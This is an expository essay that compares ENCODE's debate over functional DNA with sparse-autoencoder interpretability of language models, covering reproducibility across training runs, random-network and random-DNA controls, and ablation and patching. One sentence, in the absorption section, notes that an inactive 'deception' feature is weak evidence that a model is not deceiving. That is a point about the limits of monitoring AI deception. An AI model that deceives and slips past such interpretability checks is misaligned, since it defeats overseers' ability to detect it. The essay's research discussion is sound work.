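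The best argument that features are more than products of the dictionary comes from evidence that was not used to train it. Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionary only to rebuild activations, with no information about how the rest of the model used them. Yet the Arabic feature made Arabic tokens more likely to come next, as its label would suggest. When Claude used features' labels to predict which tokens they promoted, it was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for neurons and 50 per cent for guessing. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model from a different random starting point and found an Arabic feature whose activity correlated with that of the first at 0.91.

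Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet also generalise in ways that would be hard to explain if the dictionary had merely memorised patterns in text. Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionary on text alone, but the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was also active on pictures of the bridge. Another feature was active on computer functions that add numbers, and even on a function that did no addition itself but called another function that did.

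The simplicity of an SAE's encoder is another reason to think the model could use these directions. The encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own layers, so if it can detect a feature in one step, a later layer probably could too. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because a more powerful method might extract information that the model couldn't reach.

Together, these results are good evidence that models use some of these directions, although the team picked the Arabic feature because it was easy to analyse. They are weaker evidence that the directions are the model's own units. If researchers amplified "Paris in April", the model might well write about Paris in the spring, even if it had only represented the city and the month separately.

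## Whether a repeated measurement finds the same parts

ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as a functional element if it showed a "reproducible" biochemical signature, meaning one that appears again when researchers repeat the experiment. Interpretability researchers can run a similar check by training a second dictionary on the same language model. They have often found that a large share of the features in the first dictionary don't appear in the second.

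### The irreproducible discovery rate

An assay such as ChIP-seq produces a list of scored peaks, which are the places where the signal stands out. The strongest peaks are probably real and the weakest are mostly noise. But different experiments and programs score peaks on different scales, so no single cut-off works for all.

*Measuring reproducibility of high-throughput experiments* (Li, Brown and colleagues, 2011) proposed finding the cut-off by comparing two replicates, or repeats of the same experiment. ENCODE adopted this method, which uses only the order of the peaks. Real peaks should rank high in both replicates, while noise should be ordered differently each time.

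Let $\Psi(t)$ be the share of all peaks that are in the top fraction $t$ of both lists. If the two rankings agree perfectly, $\Psi(t) = t$. If they are unrelated, $\Psi(t) = t^2$. In an idealised case, a fraction $t_0$ of the peaks are real and rank identically at the top of both lists, and the rest are noise in random order. Then, for $t$ above $t_0$,

$$\Psi(t) = \frac{t^2 - 2t\,t_0 + t_0}{1 - t_0}$$

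Suppose that two lists rank the same 1,000 peaks, of which 500 are real. The real peaks fill the top 500 places in both lists, and the rest are in random order. Each list's next 100 peaks have only about 20 in common, because each peak has a 100-in-500 chance of being among the other list's next 100. The two top 600s therefore share about 520 peaks, or 0.52 of the total. The sudden drop in agreement after the 500th peak shows where the noise begins.

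Real data rarely have such a sharp break, so the method estimates the probability that each peak belongs to an irreproducible group. The irreproducible discovery rate (IDR) of a set of peaks is the average of these probabilities. Three peaks with probabilities of 1, 2 and 12 per cent have an IDR of 5 per cent. Researchers accept peaks from the top down until the IDR reaches a chosen limit, such as 5 per cent. The ENCODE Project Consortium used a limit of 1 per cent for its list of 62,403 transcription start sites.

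### Real signals that do nothing

Li and colleagues call the peaks they want to keep "genuine", meaning only that these peaks aren't noise. A transcription factor's motif (the short sequence it recognises) can occur by accident, like the useless TATAAA in Graur's example. Such a copy can easily pass the test, because the protein binds there in both replicates and the peak ranks high in both lists.

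Chance motifs are a serious problem because the DNA sequence doesn't change between replicates. The consortium found a strong motif in 86 per cent of the segments occupied by sequence-specific transcription factors, so binding seems to depend heavily on the sequence. A peak's rank reflects the strength of the signal, not what the binding does for the cell, so a strong accidental site can pass the test while a weak site that a gene depends on fails it. A stricter limit would remove the weak site before the accidental one.

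Two replicates can also repeat the same error. Some repetitive regions give misleadingly high signals in ChIP-seq, and *Practical Guidelines for the Comprehensive Analysis of ChIP-seq Data* recommends removing them before measuring how well replicates agree. ENCODE excluded such regions, 0.39 per cent of the genome, from most of its analyses. Once researchers have dealt with such errors, a low IDR is good evidence that the signal at a site is real.

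Even then, the IDR can hide disagreement if researchers calculate it only for peaks found in both replicates. *A Survival Copula Mixture Model for Comparing Two Genomic Rank Lists* (2013) compared two ENCODE replicates for the protein NF-kB. The shared sites had an IDR of 1.5 per cent, but they made up only 39 per cent of one list and 20.5 per cent of the other. In *Variable reproducibility in genome-scale public data* (2015), Devailly, Mantsoki and colleagues examined 57 sets of ENCODE replicates and judged a third of them discordant.

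### Training the same dictionary twice

Every ChIP-seq peak has coordinates on the genome, so it is easy to tell whether two replicates found the same one. But the 500th feature in one dictionary has no special connection to the 500th in another, so researchers have to match features by comparing their directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

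Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. An algorithm then paired the features one to one to maximize their average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular, so two features would almost never meet this threshold by chance.

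When Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same Pythia model, only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features still had convincing labels, so a good label doesn't show that another run would find the feature. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automated label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English.

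Later studies used more runs. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs at each of several settings on Pythia 70M. Both used TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest entries for each token instead of penalising every nonzero entry.

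| Model | Features in the dictionary | What counted as recurring | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | A match in a second run | 30% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | A match in a second run | 42% |
| GPT-2 ($k$ = 64) | 16,384 | A match in at least 95% of the other 95 runs | 52% |
| Pythia 70M ($k$ = 64) | 8,192 | A match in both other runs | 64% |
| Pythia 70M ($k$ = 256) | 8,192 | A match in both other runs | 3% |

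The rows are only roughly comparable, because the last three required only that decoder directions match. But Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries overlapped less when other settings were fixed. All of these dictionaries are much smaller than Anthropic's catalogues, which contain millions of features. If the trend continues, a second training run at that size would share even less with the first, although Anthropic used a sparsity penalty, which tends to give more stable features than TopK.

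### Which features come back

In the GPT-2 study, only about 10 per cent of the features were clearly unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5 per cent of the other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of stable features and, separately, samples of four times as many unstable features, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the predictions the model made using it. The unstable features also responded more often to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words.

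Stability is therefore a useful clue to importance, much as ENCODE's marks were more common in constrained DNA. The clue is imperfect, partly because stable features also tended to have higher activations, so removing one takes away more of the reconstruction.

The unstable features pointed in different directions from run to run but lay in much the same region of activation space, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. The SAEs almost always recovered the other 80, while the features for those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that SAEs can divide the same region differently in each run, although it doesn't prove that all unstable features in real models arise this way.

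Lim and colleagues found that researchers can often identify the stable features without training a second dictionary. They combined six measurements from a single run into a score, including how often a feature is active and how close its direction is to its neighbours'. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the score ranked the stable one higher about 87 per cent of the time. Surprisingly, features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. A feature in a crowded region could match a neighbour of its true counterpart, but matched features were mostly active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

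### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

Longer training reduced the unstable share of features in the GPT-2 study, but the share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. An SAE with the usual sparsity penalty gave much more repeatable features, with 81 per cent stable and 0.3 per cent unstable, but it explained only 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at a similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off by pooling features from separate runs, keeping the ones that recurred most, and briefly training the result. The new dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as the originals, but making it required many training runs.

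*Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement between SAEs with 65,000 features trained on Gemma 2 2B, after tying each feature's encoder direction more closely to its decoder direction. It also warns that another proposed remedy had seemed to work only because the SAEs being compared started from the same initial weights. Measuring one batch of cells twice would overstate reproducibility in the same way.

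*Position* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should prioritise consistency, and reports that suitably designed TopK SAEs can reach an average feature similarity of 0.80 between runs. This average doesn't mean that 80 per cent of features recur. If half the features had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

Two dictionaries can also both perform well yet contain different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, a TopK-style SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 29 per cent of its features closely matched features in the reference. They proved that more data will eventually make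 two dictionaries agree if, among other conditions, the best solution is unique apart from the order of the features. Nobody knows whether real language models meet that condition.

### Splitting, merging and absorption

Changing the size of a dictionary changes its features too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs trained on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. They asked whether any size gives a canonical list, meaning one that is unique and complete and whose features can't be divided further.

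They first moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features generally improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction because they supplied information it lacked. Many of the remaining features were versions of ones the smaller dictionary already had, and adding them usually made the reconstruction worse by counting the same information twice.

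Some features split as a dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary, one of them for digits. Other features merge, as in the hypothetical "Paris in April" example. To look for merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. It broke the Albert Einstein feature into simpler ones, including science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein feature may include more than the listed components.

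Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined a feature from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. The feature seemed to respond to words starting with S but was inactive on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter. A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small "starts with S" component. This component was only about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature's activation was about five times as high, so it contributed roughly the same amount.

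Removing the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. Removing it had little effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" component out of the feature's direction. So the model was using that component, even though the feature labelled "starts with S" was inactive.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so one combined feature can be active instead of two, which lowers the penalty just as it does for "Paris in April". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, on three language models, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't seem to solve the problem. Because the same penalty applies in every run, a second run may well leave similar gaps, so agreement between runs wouldn't reveal them. It would therefore be risky to treat an inactive "deception"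 feature as evidence that a model isn't being deceptive.

### Maps at different scales

Two dictionaries can disagree without either being wrong, just as a road atlas and a street plan of the same city show different numbers of roads. Chanin and colleagues accept that splitting a feature for the letter L into upper and lower case needn't be a problem. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

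A behaviour can also have more than one valid circuit-level explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found several circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and several interpretations of a single circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different parts but interchangeable functions in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in larger pre-trained models and found that alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high.

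The comparison with maps has limits, because two accurate maps can leave out different things but can't contradict each other. If one circuit predicts that a change to the input will alter the model's answer and another predicts that it won't, at least one is wrong. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

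Even where the reply works, it supports only modest claims. Researchers can still say that a dictionary describes a layer's activations well, or that a particular region of activation space carries certain information. But they can't treat the number of features in a dictionary as the number of concepts in the model, or conclude that a model lacks a concept because one dictionary has no feature for it.

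If a feature is one of the model's own units, it should recur in dictionaries trained with different random seeds, since otherwise the choice of unit depends on the seed. Recurrence isn't needed to show that changing a certain direction alters the model's output, because researchers can test that direction even if only one run finds it. But recurrence can't establish that the model uses a feature. Every dictionary trained on a layer may contain a feature for text length even if no later layer uses it, just as every replicate of an ENCODE experiment may contain a peak at the same motif even if that motif has no function.

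## Controls with random DNA and random networks

Before drawing conclusions from a binding site or a feature that passes a test, researchers need to know how often something without the function would also pass. They can estimate this rate with a null model, a control that they know lacks the property of interest. In the Bayes calculation for biochemical signatures, the control's pass rate estimates the missing term, $P(S \mid \neg F)$.

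The computational biologist Sean Eddy suggested a control of this kind for ENCODE in *The ENCODE project* (2013). Biologists would put a million or more bases of random DNA into a cell and compare their activity with the cell's own genome. If the random DNA were nearly as active, ENCODE's 80 per cent would be about what we should expect from a genome with no functions. A decade later nobody had done this at full scale, because so much synthetic DNA is difficult to handle, but biologists had tested many shorter sequences.

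### Short sequences and reporter genes

In a reporter assay, researchers place a short piece of DNA next to a gene whose output is easy to measure, and see whether the output changes. They can test thousands of pieces at once, including random ones.

*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a 2026 review, reports that about 10 per cent of short random sequences work as promoters in the bacterium *E. coli*, and 60 per cent become active after a single mutation. Promoters arise about three times as readily from random DNA as from the bacterium's own, which contains fewer near-matches to the sites that activating proteins recognise. So a genome can be less active than random DNA, presumably because selection has removed some accidental promoters. In fruit-fly embryos, random sequences often drive a reporter gene in the middle and late stages of development but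 rarely in the early ones. A single control therefore can't serve for every cell type that ENCODE tested.

On the day ENCODE published, The Finch and Pea's *ENCODE Decodes the genome… but how much is functional?* (2012) announced a reporter assay of more than 1,000 random sequences and several thousand genomic ones. Michael White and colleagues published this work in 2013, comparing about 1,300 sequences that the protein Crx binds in mouse photoreceptors with about 3,000 controls. The bound sequences activated the reporter strongly. Unbound sequences with just as many Crx motifs did no better than background, even though the assay tested both kinds outside their usual surroundings. This result favours ENCODE, because it shows that a map of binding contains information that a list of motifs doesn't.

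Both sides can cite a similar assay of the tumour-suppressing protein TP53. *Multiplex enhancer-reporter assays uncover unsophisticated TP53 enhancer logic* reports that 350 of 859 binding peaks, or 40.7 per cent, raised the reporter's output when TP53 was abundant, compared with only 0.95 to 1.6 per cent of the control regions. Bound sites were therefore at least 25 times as likely as control regions to respond, but most still didn't produce a clear response.

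Reporter assays are also limited because they test DNA outside its natural chromatin. *High-resolution genome-wide functional dissection of transcriptional regulatory regions and nucleotides in human* found that 52 per cent of the regions active in its assay lay in chromatin that the cell marks as repressed or inactive. Such a region could drive a gene, but may never do so at its normal position in the genome.

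In the cell, closed chromatin keeps proteins away from many motifs that occur by chance. According to *A Transcription Factor-Centric View of Transcription Regulation*, assays typically find a protein bound at only thousands of its potential sites. But if even 0.5 per cent of a million useless sites were bound, the catalogue would still contain 5,000 useless peaks for that protein.

### A human gene written backwards

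In *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024) came closest to running Eddy's experiment in a mammal. They built a copy of about 101,000 bases of human DNA around the gene *HPRT1* with the bases in reverse order, so that GATTACA would become ACATTAG. Reversal keeps the length, the proportions of the four bases and the positions of repeats, but destroys the gene and the regulatory signals that evolved around it. Many motifs still occur by chance. Software predicted about 18,000 binding sites for yeast proteins in the reversed DNA and, at a loose threshold, about 20,000 for mouse proteins.

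In yeast, the reversed DNA was active throughout. It had open chromatin, a histone mark typical of promoters, and about as much RNA as yeast's own gene-dense genome. The reversed and unreversed human DNA each had about three times as many transcription start sites per 100,000 bases as the yeast genome. The team inserted a gene that yeast needs to make the amino acid histidine at eight of these sites, four in each version, and all eight strains could grow without added histidine. Luthra, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory activity is the default DNA state in eukaryotes*, likewise found that yeast transcribed more than 99 per cent of the bases in DNA that had no evolutionary history in yeast. Transcription alone is therefore almost no evidence of function in yeast.

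Mouse embryonic stem cells gave the opposite result. The reversed DNA showed no open chromatin and no sign of active transcription. It yielded between zero and four RNA reads, compared with a median of 10 to 30 for equally long gene-free stretches of the mouse genome. The unreversed human gene worked normally in the same cells and made up for the loss of the mouse version, so the cells were evidently able to transcribe inserted DNA.

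Camellato and colleagues suspected that the reversal itself had silenced the DNA. It had increased the number of CG pairs, where a C comes directly before a G, from 1,202 to 4,499, and these pairs attract proteins that add a repressive histone mark. When the team built a version without any CG pairs, the mark disappeared but the DNA stayed silent.

This helps ENCODE's case because it suggests that mammalian cells don't transcribe DNA indiscriminately. Camellato and colleagues conclude that transcription substantially above the background level may well be functional, though they think much of the low-level transcription across the genome may be experimental noise. Despite its title, the paper by Luthra and colleagues doesn't directly contradict them, because its evidence about humans came from computational predictions.

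The result gives less support to the figure of 80 per cent. One of the signatures in ENCODE's definition of a functional element is a specific chromatin structure that appears reproducibly. The silent DNA carried the repressive histone mark at two different places in the mouse genome, so parts of a reversed human gene would count as functional elements in a mouse.

One sequence in one cell type is also a small sample. On average, the human genome has one long non-coding RNA without signs of conservation every 50,000 to 100,000 bases. If these were scattered at random, a stretch as long as the reversed sequence would contain none 13 to 37 per cent of the time. Other cell types might have proteins that recognise the reversed sequence's chance motifs.

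Junk DNA isn't random, either. Much of it consists of old transposable elements, which may retain parts of the promoters they once used to copy themselves. Reversing the DNA destroys those parts too, so real junk could be more active than the control. This might explain why the mouse's geneless regions produced more RNA than the reversed DNA. But some of those regions may also have functions, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

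### Features from untrained networks

For a language model, the obvious control is a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. (Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all language models.) They compared each trained model with three random versions:

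- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the learned embeddings left in place. These are the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network.

They also ran a trained model on noise by giving each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. The word "dog" then had a different embedding each time, so labels should do no better than guessing.

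A language model labelled 100 features from each dictionary, then used the labels to judge which marked tokens activated each feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Bricken's team had also found that label scores separated trained from random networks when the network had only one layer, so the scores seem to separate the two less well as networks get larger.

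Random networks can produce well-labelled features because text already has structure, which the network passes on. Suppose that an activation is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions for concepts and $z$ is a list with few nonzero entries. If a random layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so a new dictionary can still find them. For example, if "Tuesday" always enters the network as the same numbers, a feature can respond to whatever the random layers turn those numbers into. Labeling that feature "the word Tuesday" would be correct and score well. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that small random networks could preserve this sparse structure and perhaps strengthen it.

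They expected trained networks to have more abstract features, and measured this by how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different words has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, whereas in random ones it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. So the trained and random models had different features, even though their label scores were nearly the same. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer.

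Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that sparse autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. They mention an earlier study of chess-playing networks, in which dictionaries recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest the results differ because rare patterns in text tend to line up with concepts, while rare patterns in chess positions don't necessarily do so.

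### Dictionaries with random directions

Researchers can also keep the trained language model and randomise the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this in three ways. The first froze the decoder at random values, so every feature had a random direction. The second froze the encoder at random values, so random weights determined which texts activated each feature. The third, called "soft-frozen", let the directions move during training but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

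The table gives average results for dictionaries of 73,728 features trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well the best single feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether researchers can use the features to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
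|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Features from the soft-frozen dictionary also had labels nearly as good as those of the fully trained one, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90.

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" trained dictionaries, but this comparison uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches the trained dictionaries on every test. Across the models and layers tested, trained dictionaries were significantly ahead in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. A fairer summary is that training the dictionary helps, but often by less than one would hope.

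The soft-frozen dictionary, which came closest overall, is also far from random. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could reach 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting point. That rules out a close match, but 0.6 would still be about 29 times the typical chance value. Better evidence for their view comes from their test with a tighter limit of 0.95, which allows at most 0.31 with a perpendicular concept. The probing score fell only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

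Their experiment with artificial data doesn't depend on the choice of baseline, because they knew the right answer. They generated activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and tested four designs of sparse autoencoder. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones, so an autoencoder can score well on reconstruction and still miss most rare concepts.

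Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain appeared to respond because the researchers used a standard analysis that tested a huge number of small regions without correcting for how many would pass by chance. That mistake is easy to fix. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar false discoveries, and that some of their causes are harder to fix.

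It recommends running the whole analysis on many random networks as well as the trained one. If $k$ out of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, and the p-value is below 0.05 only if at most four random networks match or exceed the trained network's score.

The paper applies this test to classifier probes. In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did significantly better than those on the random versions only in the middle layers.

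The third experiment used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random networks kept the learned embeddings, which already explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network, while the trained layers increased it slightly. So most of the information came from the embeddings, though the trained layers also contributed.

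*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a failed test does not show that the information is absent. A layer of BERT may contain plenty of information about parts of speech even if random layers would preserve as much.

### When 90 features pass and 85 controls pass

Suppose we run the same test on 100 features from a trained network and 100 from a random network, and 90 features from the trained network pass, compared with 85 from the random network. The difference of five understates how many of the trained network's features are genuine, meaning that they have the property the test is meant to detect. Most genuine features would have passed even if the test could not detect that property.

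Let $t$ be the pass rate of the trained features and $c$ that of the controls. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the trained features are genuine and pass at a rate $s$, while the rest pass as often as the controls. Then $t = \pi s + (1-\pi)c$, so

$$\pi = \frac{t-c}{s-c}$$

If genuine features always pass ($s$ = 1), the share of trained features that are genuine is 0.05/0.15, or a third. If they pass 95 per cent of the time, the share is half, and if they pass 90 per cent of the time, it is 100 per cent. The same scores are therefore compatible with anywhere from 33 to 100 genuine features.

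The sample is also too small. The difference of five percentage points has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −4 to 14. Testing 10,000 features of each kind would narrow the interval to between 4 and 6 points, but it still wouldn't show whether a third of the features were genuine or all of them. To determine that, researchers would have to measure how often genuine features pass.

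The TP53 assay had a much lower pass rate than the example with features, but a pass was stronger evidence. With $t$ = 0.407 and $c$ = 0.016, at least 40 per cent of all the binding peaks tested really respond to TP53, as do at least 98 per cent of the peaks that passed. The corresponding minimum among the features that passed is only 37 per cent.

### What a control should hold fixed

All of this assumes that the controls pass as often as trained features that aren't genuine. A good control would therefore match the real thing in every respect that affects the test, except for the property in question. Each of the controls described here removes something different:

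| Control | What stays the same | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unbound DNA with the same motifs | Motifs, cell type, reporter gene | Binding predicts activity better than motifs alone |
| Reversed human DNA | Length, base composition, repeats | Evolved sequence matters |
| Fully random network | Architecture, input text | Training matters somewhere |
| Random layers, learned embeddings | Also the embeddings | The layers learned something too |
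| Random dictionary directions | Trained model and its activations | Learning the directions matters |

Random directions in a trained model are closer to Eddy's experiment than a fully random network is. Random DNA goes into a working cell, whose proteins evolved to read DNA, whereas no part of a fully random network has been trained to use its features.

Neither control shows that the parts resembling it are useless. The reversed human DNA had no selected-effect function in yeast, because it had never been there before. But it had a causal role once the biologists put the histidine gene beside it, because the yeast then needed that DNA to grow without added histidine. Similarly, a random network could easily have a feature for the word "not", because the word is in its input. A trained network could have the same feature and use it to classify "not good" as criticism. The labels for the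 two features would get the same score, even though only the trained network would use its feature to interpret text.

The best controls for testing whether a model uses its features would be directions from the same layer of the same trained model. They would be active as often and as strongly as the features being tested, and as easy to label, but would have no effect on later layers. Randomising the weights can't produce these controls, because researchers first have to find out which of the trained model's directions have no effect.

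## Removing and changing parts of genomes and networks

The most direct way to find out whether a part does anything is to remove or change it and see what happens. This tests for a causal role in Cummins's sense, as long as the experimenter has chosen a capacity to measure, such as a mouse's survival or the accuracy of a language model's answers.

### Deleting and silencing DNA

Geneticists can breed mice that lack a chosen stretch of DNA, or they can leave the DNA in place and silence it. In CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), a guide molecule leads a protein to a particular sequence in a living cell, and the protein keeps the cell from using that sequence. Different cells can receive different guides, so one experiment can silence many genes or candidate enhancers and measure how silencing each one changes the cells' RNA.

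In 2004, geneticists bred mice without gene deserts, which are very long stretches of DNA containing no genes. Mice bred without ultraconserved elements, which have barely changed during mammalian evolution, followed in 2007. Both kinds of mice looked normal. The first result is expected if much of the DNA between genes is junk. The second is harder to explain that way, because something must have removed mutations from those elements for millions of years. A normal-looking mouse is therefore weak evidence that the missing DNA did nothing.

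One possible explanation is redundancy. Suppose either of two enhancers is enough to switch on a gene. Deleting one has no visible effect, but deleting both disables the gene. A screen that silences one element at a time would record both as useless. Testing every pair among 1,000 candidates would take 499,500 tests, and some functions may have more than one backup.

An element may also matter only in cells or conditions that the experiment did not test. Silencing an enhancer for eye development will probably do nothing to leukaemia cells. A mouse in a warm cage with unlimited food may never need a sequence that would help it survive a hard winter.

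Other effects are too small to detect in a laboratory, though selection can act on them. Suppose 90 per cent of normal mice survive to adulthood, and a deletion lowers this to 89.9 per cent. In a species with an effective population of 10,000, selection could easily preserve DNA with a benefit of that size. But to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a laboratory would need about 1.4 million mice in each group. With 50 in each group, it would reliably detect the effect only if survival fell below about 70 per cent.

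The share of candidate enhancers that pass a CRISPRi screen can therefore be well below the share that matter. Suppose that silencing 100 out of 1,000 candidates changes the activity of a nearby gene. If the screen detects only half of the enhancers that matter in those cells, the true number is 200, and others may matter in other cells. (Some of the 100 could also be false alarms, so researchers need to silence control sequences too.)

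Deletion can also make a DNA sequence look more important than it is. Removing a spacer might cause harm even though the order of its bases doesn't matter. Replacing it with scrambled DNA of the same length would reveal this.

### Ablation, patching and steering

A language model is easier to experiment on. Researchers can run it twice on the same text with a single change between the runs, so they can measure even tiny effects. They mostly use three kinds of intervention:

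- Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting its output to zero or to its average over similar texts.
- Activation patching replaces an activation with the one that the model computed for a different text.
- Steering adds or amplifies a feature while the model is running.

Setting a component to zero can be misleading, because the component may never normally have that value. The model might then fail because of the unusual value rather than the missing information. Replacing the component's value with its average across texts disrupts the model less, since it keeps what the texts have in common and removes only what distinguishes them.

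Patching can show what information an activation carries. Suppose researchers give a model the sentence "The city of Paris is located in the country of" but replace one of its activations with the corresponding activation from the same sentence about Tokyo. If the model now outputs "Japan", the patched activation contained information that the model uses to name the country.

Redundancy is a problem in networks too. GPT-2 completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) describes the circuit that earlier researchers found for this task. It consists of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some copy the correct name to the output, and "backup" heads can take over if these main heads fail. Ablating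 a main head can therefore make it look less important than it is.

### Nine features that a task depends on

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small sets of features mattered for tasks that Gemma 2 2B can solve using information in the prompt. In one task, the prompt contains arbitrary rules, for example that "produce" and "smell" together mean "find". The model then gets a jumble of words containing one of these combinations and has to give the matching answer.

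The researchers looked for features that were consistently active on at least 90 per cent of the prompts across different sets of rules. In a TopK dictionary of about 65,000 features, only nine qualified. When they ablated all nine at the last token of prompts the model had answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100 to 18.4 per cent.

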